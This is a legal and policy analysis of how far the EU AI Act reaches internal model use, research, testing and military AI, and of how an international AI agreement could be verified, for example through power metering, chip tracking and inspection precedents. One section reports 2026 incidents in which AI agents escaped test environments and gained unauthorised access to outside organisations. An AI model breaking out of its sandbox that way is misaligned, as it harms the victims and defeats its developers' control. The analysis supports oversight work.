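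The readings also concern AI systems, while Chapter V regulates models. Article 2(1) covers a general-purpose model only when its provider places it on the market. Pistillo bridges this gap with Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under the recital, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Internal research would usually meet this condition, because a model needs software tools and access to computers to do much useful work. Pistillo adds that excluding such models would be perverse, since the Act would then cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable models.

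Recital 97 makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing others with a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. This supports Pistillo's position on those models, which are the ones that matter most.

The Commission's later guidance helps Pistillo's argument less. The guidelines give nine examples of placing a model on the market, according to the law firm Freshfields. Eight involve giving outsiders access, and the ninth is use for internal processes. Pistillo cites the ninth as support, but the Commission's *General FAQ* limits it to processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect people's rights in the Union. A model that writes code for a product on sale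 in Europe might qualify, but one that only helps to design an unreleased successor probably would not. That second use is the one that would matter most to an international agreement.

The EU's court would have to choose between these interpretations. A recital can help it interpret the Act but cannot override the articles, and the Commission's guidance does not bind it. Apollo Research acknowledges in its summary of the memorandum that some doubt remains about general-purpose models.

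### The exclusions for research and testing

Article 2(6) excludes an AI system or model if scientific research and development was the "sole purpose" for which its provider built it and put it into service. A developer might claim that this exclusion covers a model used only to design better models.

Pistillo thinks the exclusion is much narrower, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research without defining either. He borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up a production process counts as product development. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research. Work on the reinforcement learning that a company uses for its commercial models would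 be product development.

The analogy is useful but doesn't resolve the question. Pistillo himself notes that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN is enormous and still scientific, so size alone can't determine whether work counts as science. Purpose is also unreliable, since a general discovery about how models learn may end up in next year's product. Inspectors enforcing a treaty with such an exclusion would have to decide why a company ran an experiment, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

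Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, also read Article 2(6) narrowly, but they see this as a problem because university researchers might fall under the Act just by publishing a model alongside a paper.

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Wernick and Meding think this seems to protect the internal research of commercial companies, which may experiment fairly freely as long as the eventual product complies. Pistillo argues that the exclusion covers work done on a model but not work done by it, and that it ends when the company starts using the model internally.

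He reconciles the provisions by applying them in sequence. Suppose a company trains a model from March to May and tests it in June. In July it gives the model to its engineers, some of them in Dublin, who use it to write training code for a successor. Article 2(8) excludes the training and testing, so the Act applies only from July. If the company also builds a small model purely to study how models deceive people, Article 2(6) exempts that model even while researchers are using it.

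This interpretation gives each provision an effect, which counts in its favour. But the company could reply that its internal model is still a prototype. Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose models, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they are placed on the market. Wernick and Meding believe that general-purpose models have separate research exceptions, which they also find vague. They ask, for instance, when a model counts as used for research.

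Even if Pistillo is right on every point, the Act probably still does not cover the training run from March to May, which is the event the imagined agreement is supposed to regulate.

### Duties that begin before release

Some of the Act's duties begin before release, but only for models that a provider is going to place on the market. The law firm Steptoe points out that the duty to notify the Commission can apply before a large training run starts. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to continue only if they find the risks acceptable. Pistillo keeps these duties separate from the dispute over internal deployment. They determine how early a provider must act, not which models the Act covers.

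These duties give the AI Office some information about internal use. In the Model Report for a product, the company must describe how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. A company that never placed a model on the European market would not have to write this report.

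A provider's duties may therefore depend on its intentions. Suppose two companies carried out identical training runs of 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The first would have to notify the Commission if it planned to sell its model in Europe that autumn, while the second could argue that it had no duties under the Act because it planned to keep its model. If the second company decided to sell a year later, its notice would arrive long after the training that an inspector would have wanted to observe. Inspectors can check a declared run against electricity records, but they have no similar way to check what a company intended to do with the model.

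### The summer 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had left its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the agent used two OpenAI models. Anthropic reported that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

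The Act covers these kinds of danger. Days before its enforcement powers began, the Commission named loss of control and "cyber offense" among the systemic risks the rules address (Fortune, 2026). The dispute is about timing, because both incidents happened during testing, before the companies had placed the models on the EU market.

In its October requests, the Commission asked, among other things, whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape from a test puts it into service.

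An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

Scannell's argument is closer to the text. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and nobody suggests that OpenAI meant its agent to enter Hugging Face. Under Article 2(1), an effect on the European market is not enough by itself to make the Act apply. The clause on output comes closest to covering such effects, but it concerns AI systems, and it would be odd to say that the victim of a break-in "uses" the intruder's output. Pistillo's broad interpretation does little to help the Commission,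 because he too leaves testing outside the Act.

Wernick and Meding explain that the testing exclusion does not cover real-world tests of high-risk systems. This exception might give the Commission some support, but the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not describe an accidental escape. The exception also belongs to a different part of the Act from the rules on general-purpose models.

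*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg for a more promising argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If a company later sold one of the models in Europe, the Commission could say that the company had neglected a duty that began during development. The company would reply that Article 2(8) excludes testing and that a voluntary code cannot override that exclusion. The Commission could answer that the duty to assess systemic risk comes from Article 55 of the Act and that the Code only explains it.

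Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. If one of these cases reached the EU's court, the judges could settle how far the testing exclusion goes.

A victory for the Commission would still be of limited use to treaty negotiators. Under the official's interpretation, the authority gains its power when a model escapes, but a verification body would want to examine the test environment beforehand. The authority must also learn of the escape, and members of the EU's scientific panel are concerned that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report.

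### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a company that sells one system to both an army and a bank must still follow the Act when selling to the bank.

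The exclusion mentions systems but not models. The Commission could therefore argue that a general-purpose model on the European market remains subject to Chapter V even when an army builds a weapon system on it. This argument fails for a model that a defence laboratory trains for itself, because the laboratory never places it on the market.

*Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies excluding military AI partly on the grounds that public international law governs defence policy. That supports leaving military AI out of an EU regulation, but not out of a treaty, which would itself be part of international law.

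A treaty that copied Article 2(3) would also copy its unclear boundary between national security and public security. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website for legal scholarship, describes the two as hard to separate and the exclusion as in tension with earlier EU case law. A system that searches police records for terrorist plots could arguably belong to either category. Within the EU, a court may eventually decide such cases. Under the treaty, each government would probably classify its own programmes, and it could stop declaring a training run by moving it to the defence ministry.

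### Scope clauses for an international agreement

A treaty would need a trigger that works earlier than placing a model on the market. The main options would cover quite different activities:

| Trigger | What it brings in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a threshold | Large runs for any purpose, with or without a release | Capable models from smaller runs; research done by a finished model |
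| Development of a general-purpose model | Planning, early experiments and smaller runs | Specialised models; later use of a finished model |
| A data centre above a certain size | All work at the site, including secret and military work | Smaller sites; sites in states outside the agreement |
| Internal use of a very capable model | AI that helps to build better AI | The training run that produced the model |
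| An effect outside the developer | Escapes and attacks | Everything that happens before the harm |

Compute is the natural starting point for the imagined agreement, because governments could build on the EU's notification rules. But a clause about training compute would miss most of the work that a finished model does. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model with 200 billion parameters as automated researchers, and each copy produces 100 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter per token, they use

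10,000 × 100 × 2 × (2 × 10^11) = 4 × 10^17 operations a second

or about 10^24 in 30 days. This is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and none of it is training. The work would occupy about 1,000 of the chips assumed earlier, a small share of a large data centre. An agreement meant to slow the use of AI to build better AI would therefore need a separate clause on internal use. California's wording is a reasonable model for it, although the developer would have to report honestly what its staff were doing. Power records would not distinguish automated AI research from other heavy use of the same chips.

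Development is the earliest trigger, but it has no obvious starting point. Companies try out ideas and plan before they train a model, and lawyers do not yet agree which of these stages the EU's own exclusion covers. This trigger would also bring in many universities, and Wernick and Meding warn that researchers lack the time, money and expertise for duties designed for companies like Google. A minimum size would protect most universities better than an exemption for science, because inspectors can count a university's chips more easily than they can judge whether its motives are scientific.

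A clause based on location would use the host state's physical control over its data centres. Inspectors could find a large building without knowing who rented the computers inside. One of the chips assumed earlier would need about 800 years for 10^25 operations, so a site with fewer than 800 of them could not complete such a run within a year. If the parties registered every site above that size, they would also include many that only forecast the weather or host ordinary business software. A developer could still link several smaller sites, or rent chips in a country that had not joined. To cover chips rented in such a country, the treaty would have to make each party responsible for what its own companies do abroad.

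These clauses would work best together. Parties could register large sites, declare each large training run before it starts, and report when a developer uses a model from such a run to help build another. Military sites might need different inspection rules, but parties should still list them. Otherwise a government could remove any data centre from the register by transferring the building to the army.

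## How does checking a state differ from supervising a company?

A government can write secrecy laws, refuse visas to inspectors and command the police guarding a site, which no company supervised by the AI Office can do. An international verification body would therefore have a harder task than the AI Office, even if it used the same forms and tests.

| | The AI Office and a provider | A verification body and a state |
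|---|---|---|
| Who may be cheating | The company | A company, the government, or both together |
| Who holds the evidence | Mostly the company, though customers and competitors can study what it sells | The company and the government, which also controls customs files and airspace |
| What access rests on | EU law, with fines for refusal | The state's consent, in the treaty and again when inspectors arrive |
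| Who decides that a rule was broken | The Commission, subject to the EU's court | The parties, or a body to which they have given the task |
| What follows | Corrective measures, a fine or withdrawal from the market | Negotiation, countermeasures by other states, or the end of the agreement |

### How a state could cheat

Under the imagined agreement, a government might run its own secret training programme. It might protect a company that was breaking the rules, for example by leaving the company's data centre out of the national declaration. Or it might order a company to turn away inspectors it was willing to admit, and Anthropic's experience in June 2026 suggests that the company would obey within hours.

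*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) distinguishes secret state projects from known developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which it treats as generally law-abiding. Inspectors can find a known developer and ask it for evidence, but they may not know that a secret project exists.

If inspectors catch a company with an unreported training run, they still have to work out whether its government knew. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring governments to report violations on their own territory, since they should learn of them sooner than an international body would. Whether a government had reported the company would then be evidence of whether it was complicit. This would work best where regulators are competent, since a country whose AI authority had only three staff might stay silent because they hadn't noticed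 the violation.

### Consent and refusal

Wasil and colleagues class visits to data centres, chip factories and developers as methods that need the suspected state's approval. Some remote search methods need permission too. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can work without permission, but aircraft need access to the airspace and electricity records require a utility's help. Aircraft can show details that satellites miss, so a state can withhold good evidence without lying if it refuses to allow flights.

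States can consent to inspections in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its parties request short-notice inspections that the host may not refuse, although Scher notes that no party has ever used this right. A treaty cannot force a state to open a military base, but Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so that inspectors would not have to prove what was inside. The EU does something similar when it fines a provider for denying access. But the Commission can collect the fine, whereas a state would face only the consequences that other states chose to impose.

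A treaty can also protect monitoring that needs no consent. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START barred the parties from interfering with each other's satellites and similar means of observation. Such a clause would matter most for finding sites that a state did not declare.

### Disputed findings

Suppose inspectors find that a declared data centre used 15 per cent more power than its declared work should need. In the EU, the Commission would decide whether the company's explanation was good enough, and the company could challenge that decision in court. Under a treaty, the government might blame a hot summer or faulty cooling, and the other parties, some of them its allies, would have to decide whether to believe it.

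Baker and colleagues propose responding to an ambiguous finding in stages. The verification body could ask for clarification, investigate the site and apply more intrusive checks there before demanding a pause or imposing partial penalties. For a serious violation, the options they list include sanctions, export controls, and other parties ceasing to comply. These measures also hurt the states that take them, so states will want stronger evidence than a regulator needs to send a warning letter, and they will tolerate few false alarms.

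### Correct declarations and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that the agreement requires. Baker and colleagues split each requirement in two. To show that a declaration is correct, inspectors must establish that the declared work took place as described and complied with the rules. To show that it is complete, they must establish that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work and that the state has no undeclared data centres or large scattered groups of chips that it could use for a violation.

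The EU regime mainly checks whether what providers report is correct, because its requests and evaluations concern known providers and models. The Commission relies mostly on the market to reveal what a provider has left out.

Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator chooses the route on which it is least likely to be caught. Suppose a verification body has a 95 per cent chance of catching a false test result, an 80 per cent chance of catching an unreported run at a declared site, and a 10 per cent chance of finding a hidden site. A state that can afford a hidden site will build one, so the body's real chance of catching that state is 10 per cent. Better model tests would not change that figure. The years and money needed to build a hidden data centre might, because a state in a hurry could prefer a riskier route.

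### Random inspections

Suppose a state declares 20 data centres, one of which is carrying out an unreported run. If inspectors choose 5 sites at random, the chance that they visit the right one is

5 / 20 = 25 per cent

This assumes that they recognise the violation when they get there. If they recognise it only half the time, their chance of success falls to 12.5 per cent. Repeated inspections help. With a fresh random choice every year, the chance of at least one visit to the offending site reaches

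1 − 0.75^5 = 76 per cent

after five years, provided the violation continues. A training run may last only a few weeks, so inspectors would also need logs or cameras that covered the time between visits.

Now suppose the run takes place at a twenty-first site that the state did not declare. Inspectors could visit all 20 declared sites every month and would still have no chance of finding the run this way, because the state they are inspecting wrote the list of sites.

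They would do better with a list from somebody else. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Suppose manufacturers' records show that a state's companies bought 400,000 chips, and the state has put 20,000 of them, or 5 per cent, in a hidden data centre. Inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. The chance that at least one is missing is

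1 − 0.95^60 = 95 per cent

A missing chip gives inspectors something specific to ask about, but it does not prove a violation, because its owner may have resold it or thrown it away. The method also depends on good records, and many existing chips changed hands before anyone was tracking them. A state with its own chip factories could falsify the records at the source.

### Six layers of verification

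Baker and colleagues, from the American research organisation RAND and elsewhere, group the possible verification methods into six layers that would be largely independent. Each complete layer is meant to cover both declared and undeclared work, so a state would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Attackers have often broken such features |
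| Network taps | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, heat or emissions that do not fit | Readings are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an employee knows about, including a hidden site | Staff may be loyal, frightened or few |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Some people lie well |
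| National intelligence | Hidden sites and programmes, without the state's consent | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

"Secure boot" lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could keep a signed record of the chip's work. Another feature, Confidential Computing, could let inspectors run an agreed test on a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer their questions. Both features would suit the cautious access that rival states might accept, if both sides could trust the chips. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. They estimate that replacing 4 million insecure chips would cost about $120 billion.

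Network taps and analogue sensors are separate devices that both sides can examine before installation. A tap records samples of the data that chips exchange, while a sensor measures a physical quantity such as electric current. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system for monitoring traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The verifier records a hash and timestamp for all of this traffic, and the operator must later show that its declared work accounts for it. The paper places undeclared computing resources "fully outside of the scope", which is reasonable because a verifier cannot attach devices to a data centre it has not found. To cover hidden sites, Baker and colleagues combine taps and sensors with chip tracking or with servers that lock themselves when they lack permission to run.

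Locks built into the chips would work in a similar way. A hidden data centre full of locked chips would stop working without regular authorisation, but older chips without locks would keep running. Locks would also enforce the rules as well as check compliance, and many governments would hesitate to buy chips that a foreign power might switch off.

The other three layers rely on many people knowing about a large project. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors from OpenAI alone, and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254. Baker and colleagues want whistleblower programmes to include regular in-person meetings with inspectors, so that an employer cannot simply block the reporting channel. Staff might also unintentionally give away a secret when inspectors interview them separately about the same month's work.

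Intelligence agencies can look for violations without anyone's permission, but they may be unwilling to reveal how they found them, which is a problem in a dispute. The Commission must show a provider its evidence before imposing a fine, while a government may ask its treaty partners to accept an accusation on trust. Baker and colleagues think rivalry between states offers some protection, because a third country might rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

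### What is ready, and what physical access can replace

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Physical inspection, export controls and rough power monitoring are available now. Chips that can be trusted to count their own operations, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, still need research. Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. By one estimate in the paper, chip-based counting would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and then another 4 years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use.

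A domestic regulator can manage without such tools for longer. The EU, for example, uses compute figures that companies report themselves. According to Ansari, a company that lies to evade a rule will mostly attack software, while a state can also tamper with hardware in its own laboratories or have a weakness built into a whole production run. Since nobody can make hardware that resists tampering by every state, Ansari wants tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find later.

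Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that verification could start earlier because physical access can often substitute for immature technology. Chips that could prove their location would spare a state many visits, but until they exist, inspectors can go to a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Inspectors given temporary access to the code can also learn what its power use should look like, which makes later power measurements more informative.

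This exchange makes a treaty possible sooner but harder to sign, because the parties would have to admit foreign inspectors to their most secret sites while the technology for protecting those secrets was still unfinished. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, and they say that most of the methods they examine need years of research before they can be used. Such access would also go well beyond what Chapter V allows.

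### A physical cross-check

With access to a site, inspectors can compare a declared run with what the chips could have done. Suppose a state declares a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations on 20,000 chips. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. Training never keeps chips fully busy, so assume a utilisation of 40 per cent. The site then performs

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second

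and the run takes

1.2 × 10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.5 × 10^6 seconds

or about 17 days. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the power demand of 100,000 H100s and their supporting equipment at about 150 megawatts, so this site would draw about 30. If the meter shows 30 megawatts for 60 days, the declared run leaves 43 days unexplained. That is enough time for another 3 × 10^25 operations. The operator may have spent those days answering customers' requests, but then the declaration should list that work as well.

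Small lies are harder to catch. If the operator claims 30 per cent utilisation, the same run should take 23 days. But if it actually achieves 40 per cent, the run finishes after 17 days, which leaves almost six days, or 4 × 10^24 operations, for something else.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined how much work an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. Some operations use far less energy than others, so the same amount of electricity can cover very different amounts of computation. From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, they calculated that hidden work could reach at most 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for the declared kind of work. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a number format that the chip processes faster. The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper limit, but they also found a schedule that would hide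 at least 0.41 of capacity. When the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions, the upper limit fell to 0.059.

The example site could perform 3 × 10^25 operations in 17 days at full capacity. If the A100 results carried over, 0.41 of that would be about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, enough to hide a second run as large as the declared one. At 0.059, the hidden work could be at most 1.8 × 10^24 operations. The meter is useful mainly when combined with the right to re-run part of the work, which is another form of access the state would have to grant.

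### Recognising hidden training

Other experiments in 2026 tested ways to identify the kind of work a chip was doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference (the use of a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They then disguised training in four ways. After being trained on some disguises, the software detected at least 99 per cent of cases for three that were new to it and 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. An extra rule raised the last figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

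In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried the opposite approach in November, using software that learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The approach suits a treaty well because inspectors do not have to guess how a state will cheat.

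Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off thousands at once, but nobody has shown this at the scale of a data centre.

Kimpson also found a weakness that matters more with states than with companies. The monitoring software needs a reference recording of permitted work from the operator's own chips. If the operator corrupts that recording, the software can miss hidden training without raising false alarms on permitted work. A government that controls the building and staff has more opportunity to do this than a company whose government wants to catch it, so inspectors would need to supervise the recording themselves.

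### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten, at the Existential Risk Observatory, argue that the search for hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as the relevant data centres get smaller. Sites of about 10 megawatts, with some 10,000 chips like the H100, are mostly detectable if nobody conceals them, because they need large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. In one test, software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

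On the assumptions above, a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations would take 35 days on 10,000 chips and a little under a year on 1,000. A patient state could therefore exceed the EU's threshold in a building that satellites would probably miss. A threshold of 10^27 would be much easier to police, although it would exempt many capable models.

Concealment makes checking a state even harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think a site near the upper end would be hard to hide. They cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest can probably be traced too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because developers are learning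 to spread one training run over several sites.

Teague and colleagues found the seabed a less likely hiding place for a data center than an underground site or a disguised factory. Power and cooling would be manageable there, but the frequent repairs that large clusters need would not. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. Satellites would be most likely to spot an underwater site during construction and maintenance. A hidden site on land would be easier to repair, but its technicians could become whistleblowers.

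An agreement that restricted research as well as large training runs would be much harder to verify. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. The imagined agreement avoids this problem because it does not restrict small experiments.

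### When supervising companies covers most of the problem

A sceptic could reply that hidden state programmes are a distraction. A few publicly known companies build most of the leading models, and several already answer the AI Office's questions. If every government supervised its own developers properly, the parties would know about most large training runs without searching for them. Known companies also own more than three-quarters of the chips, which supports this view. People with the right skills are scarce too. Scher roughly estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to the most advanced work.

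This is a good argument when applied to the imagined agreement. The agreement requires only reports and tests, so a government whose companies lead the field gives up little by being honest. Supervising known developers would also be a sensible use of a new body's limited staff.

The argument weakens as the rules get stricter. Under a cap on training, a hidden run could put one state ahead while the others held back. Scher guesses that a ban on frontier research would reduce research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Law-abiding companies would account for most of the drop, so much of the remaining work would happen where company supervision does not reach.

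Company supervision also fails if governments take over development. Scher and Thiergart assume that the main future projects will involve states. Without nationalising a laboratory, a defence ministry could hire a company's engineers and data centre under a secret contract. The company's reports to its regulator might lawfully omit that work, and its commercial models could still pass every test.

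More efficient training would weaken the argument more gradually by letting smaller and less visible organisations build capable models. A regulator that watches five companies closely would then need to know about fifty organisations, including some that sell no products.

Some of these changes would leave traces. Colleagues would almost certainly notice if several hundred well-known engineers left for unnamed government jobs, and two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring where AI researchers work. This warning sign may not last, because Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time an international agreement takes effect, and a secret project could copy such systems instead of recruiting people.

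## Which arrangement could connect company supervision to an international body?

A regulator supervises companies under its jurisdiction's law, while an international inspector checks a government under a treaty. An agreement on AI would need both, because companies train most of the models but only states can sign treaties. Governments already combine the two for nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and banking.

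Suppose a developer in Hangzhou declares one training run under the hypothetical agreement, but its data centre used enough power for two. Four existing arrangements would each handle this case differently.

| | Supranational inspector | Two levels | Jurisdictional certification | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Euratom | Nuclear and chemical inspections | Aviation, shipping and money-laundering audits | Accredited testing bodies |
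| Who declares the run | The developer, to the international body | A Chinese authority, using the developer's reports | The developer, to a Chinese regulator | The developer, to any regulator that requires it |
| Who inspects | International inspectors | The Chinese authority, then international inspectors | The Chinese regulator, which the international body audits | A national regulator or safety institute |
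| Who sees company secrets | International inspectors | The Chinese authority, and inspectors to a limited extent | The Chinese regulator | Whoever tests the model |
| Who responds to a breach | The international body, with a court behind it | China first, then the other parties | Other states, through trade restrictions | Each regulator under its own law |

The two-level arrangement suits the imagined agreement best because the host state keeps most of its companies' secrets but is not the only judge of its own declaration.

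### Euratom

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has the same members as the EU, and the Commission carries out its inspections. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), operators of plants that produce, separate or use nuclear material must declare each plant's basic technical characteristics directly to the Commission. They must also keep records that allow inspectors to account for the material, and tell their own government what they have reported.

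Article 81 of that treaty gives inspectors the right of entry that the AI Office lacks for general-purpose models:

- The Commission consults a state once, before an inspector's first assignment there.
- Inspectors who show their papers have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need.
- The state may send officials to accompany them, but the officials must not delay the work.
- If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the President decides within three days.
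- If delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards.

Once there is an order, the national authorities must make sure that the inspectors get in.

With these powers, a verification body could send inspectors to the Hangzhou data centre to read the meter and question the engineers. It could also punish the company itself. Euratom's sanctions begin with a warning and the loss of benefits such as technical assistance. The Commission can then put a company under outside administrators for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be losing its chips. But an appeal normally suspends the sanction, so a developer could finish a training run while it waited for the judgment.

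Euratom depends on a court whose orders are enforced by police in its member states. Under a similar arrangement for AI, China would have to let a foreign judge order a data centre in Hangzhou to be opened for inspection, and the United States would have to allow the same in California. Neither government is likely to accept this for an agreement that only requires reporting and testing.

The defence exemption would also work less well for AI. Euratom's inspectors must treat nuclear material the same way, whatever its intended use, until special processing for defence begins. This physical step separates military material from the rest. A data centre can switch from a chatbot to a weapons project without moving any chips, so a government could claim the exemption whenever an inspection was coming.

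Changing the rules can take a long time too. The Council of member states must agree unanimously to adapt the treaty's inspection procedures. More detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which replaced a regulation from 2005. A 2022 evaluation found that the old regulation had worked but had gradually become less effective, mostly because of technological progress (European Commission, 2025). Rules for AI inspections would need to be updated more often than every 20 years.

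The AI Office could become a regional branch of an AI Euratom. The Euratom treaty requires the Commission to check that members respect safeguards agreements with other countries and international organisations, but Chapter V of the AI Act doesn't give the AI Office a similar task. The EU would have to pass new legislation before the Office could work for an international verification body.

### Nuclear inspections at two levels

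The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous organisation within the UN system, checks that states without nuclear weapons do not build them. In most EU countries it works alongside Euratom. Under a 1973 agreement, Euratom collects the operators' accounts and reports to the IAEA. The IAEA takes Euratom's work into account to avoid duplication, but must also make its own measurements and observations.

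These independent checks need not cover everything. Suppose a national authority passes on 40 declarations, 4 of them false, and international inspectors choose 10 at random to check. The chance that they choose at least one of the false ones is

1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 70 per cent

If only one declaration is false, the chance of detecting it is 25 per cent. A national authority that protects a single favoured laboratory therefore has a good chance of avoiding detection, but it takes a considerable risk if it covers up for many companies.

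The IAEA cannot punish violators itself, but its board of 35 states can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). In Iran's case, an opposition group exposed the secret nuclear programme in 2002. The IAEA then inspected and found a violation, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and extensive monitoring in return for relief from sanctions, but the IAEA could not keep the governments in the deal. The United States left in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying.

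The Security Council would be a poor place to take a breach of an AI agreement, because the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The IAEA is also a limited model because its inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only what states without nuclear weapons declare. An AI agreement that exempted the most advanced countries in the same way would leave out the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

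### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because it binds the United States, China and Russia as well as smaller countries. It also covers private industry. Each party must set up a national authority, which collects reports from companies that make or use listed chemicals above certain quantities. The authority sends declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body with 193 member states, whose inspectors visit some of the declared plants. For AI, negotiators could set the reporting thresholds in training compute instead of chemical quantities and have inspectors visit data centres instead of chemical plants.

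A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous or abusive. The EU's scientific panel on AI, by contrast, can send an alert only if a majority votes in favour. A verification body should copy the OPCW's rule, since a suspected state can more easily find allies to delay a vote than persuade 31 governments to block an inspection.

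The convention protects secrets through "managed access". During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, and limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. But it must make a reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation.

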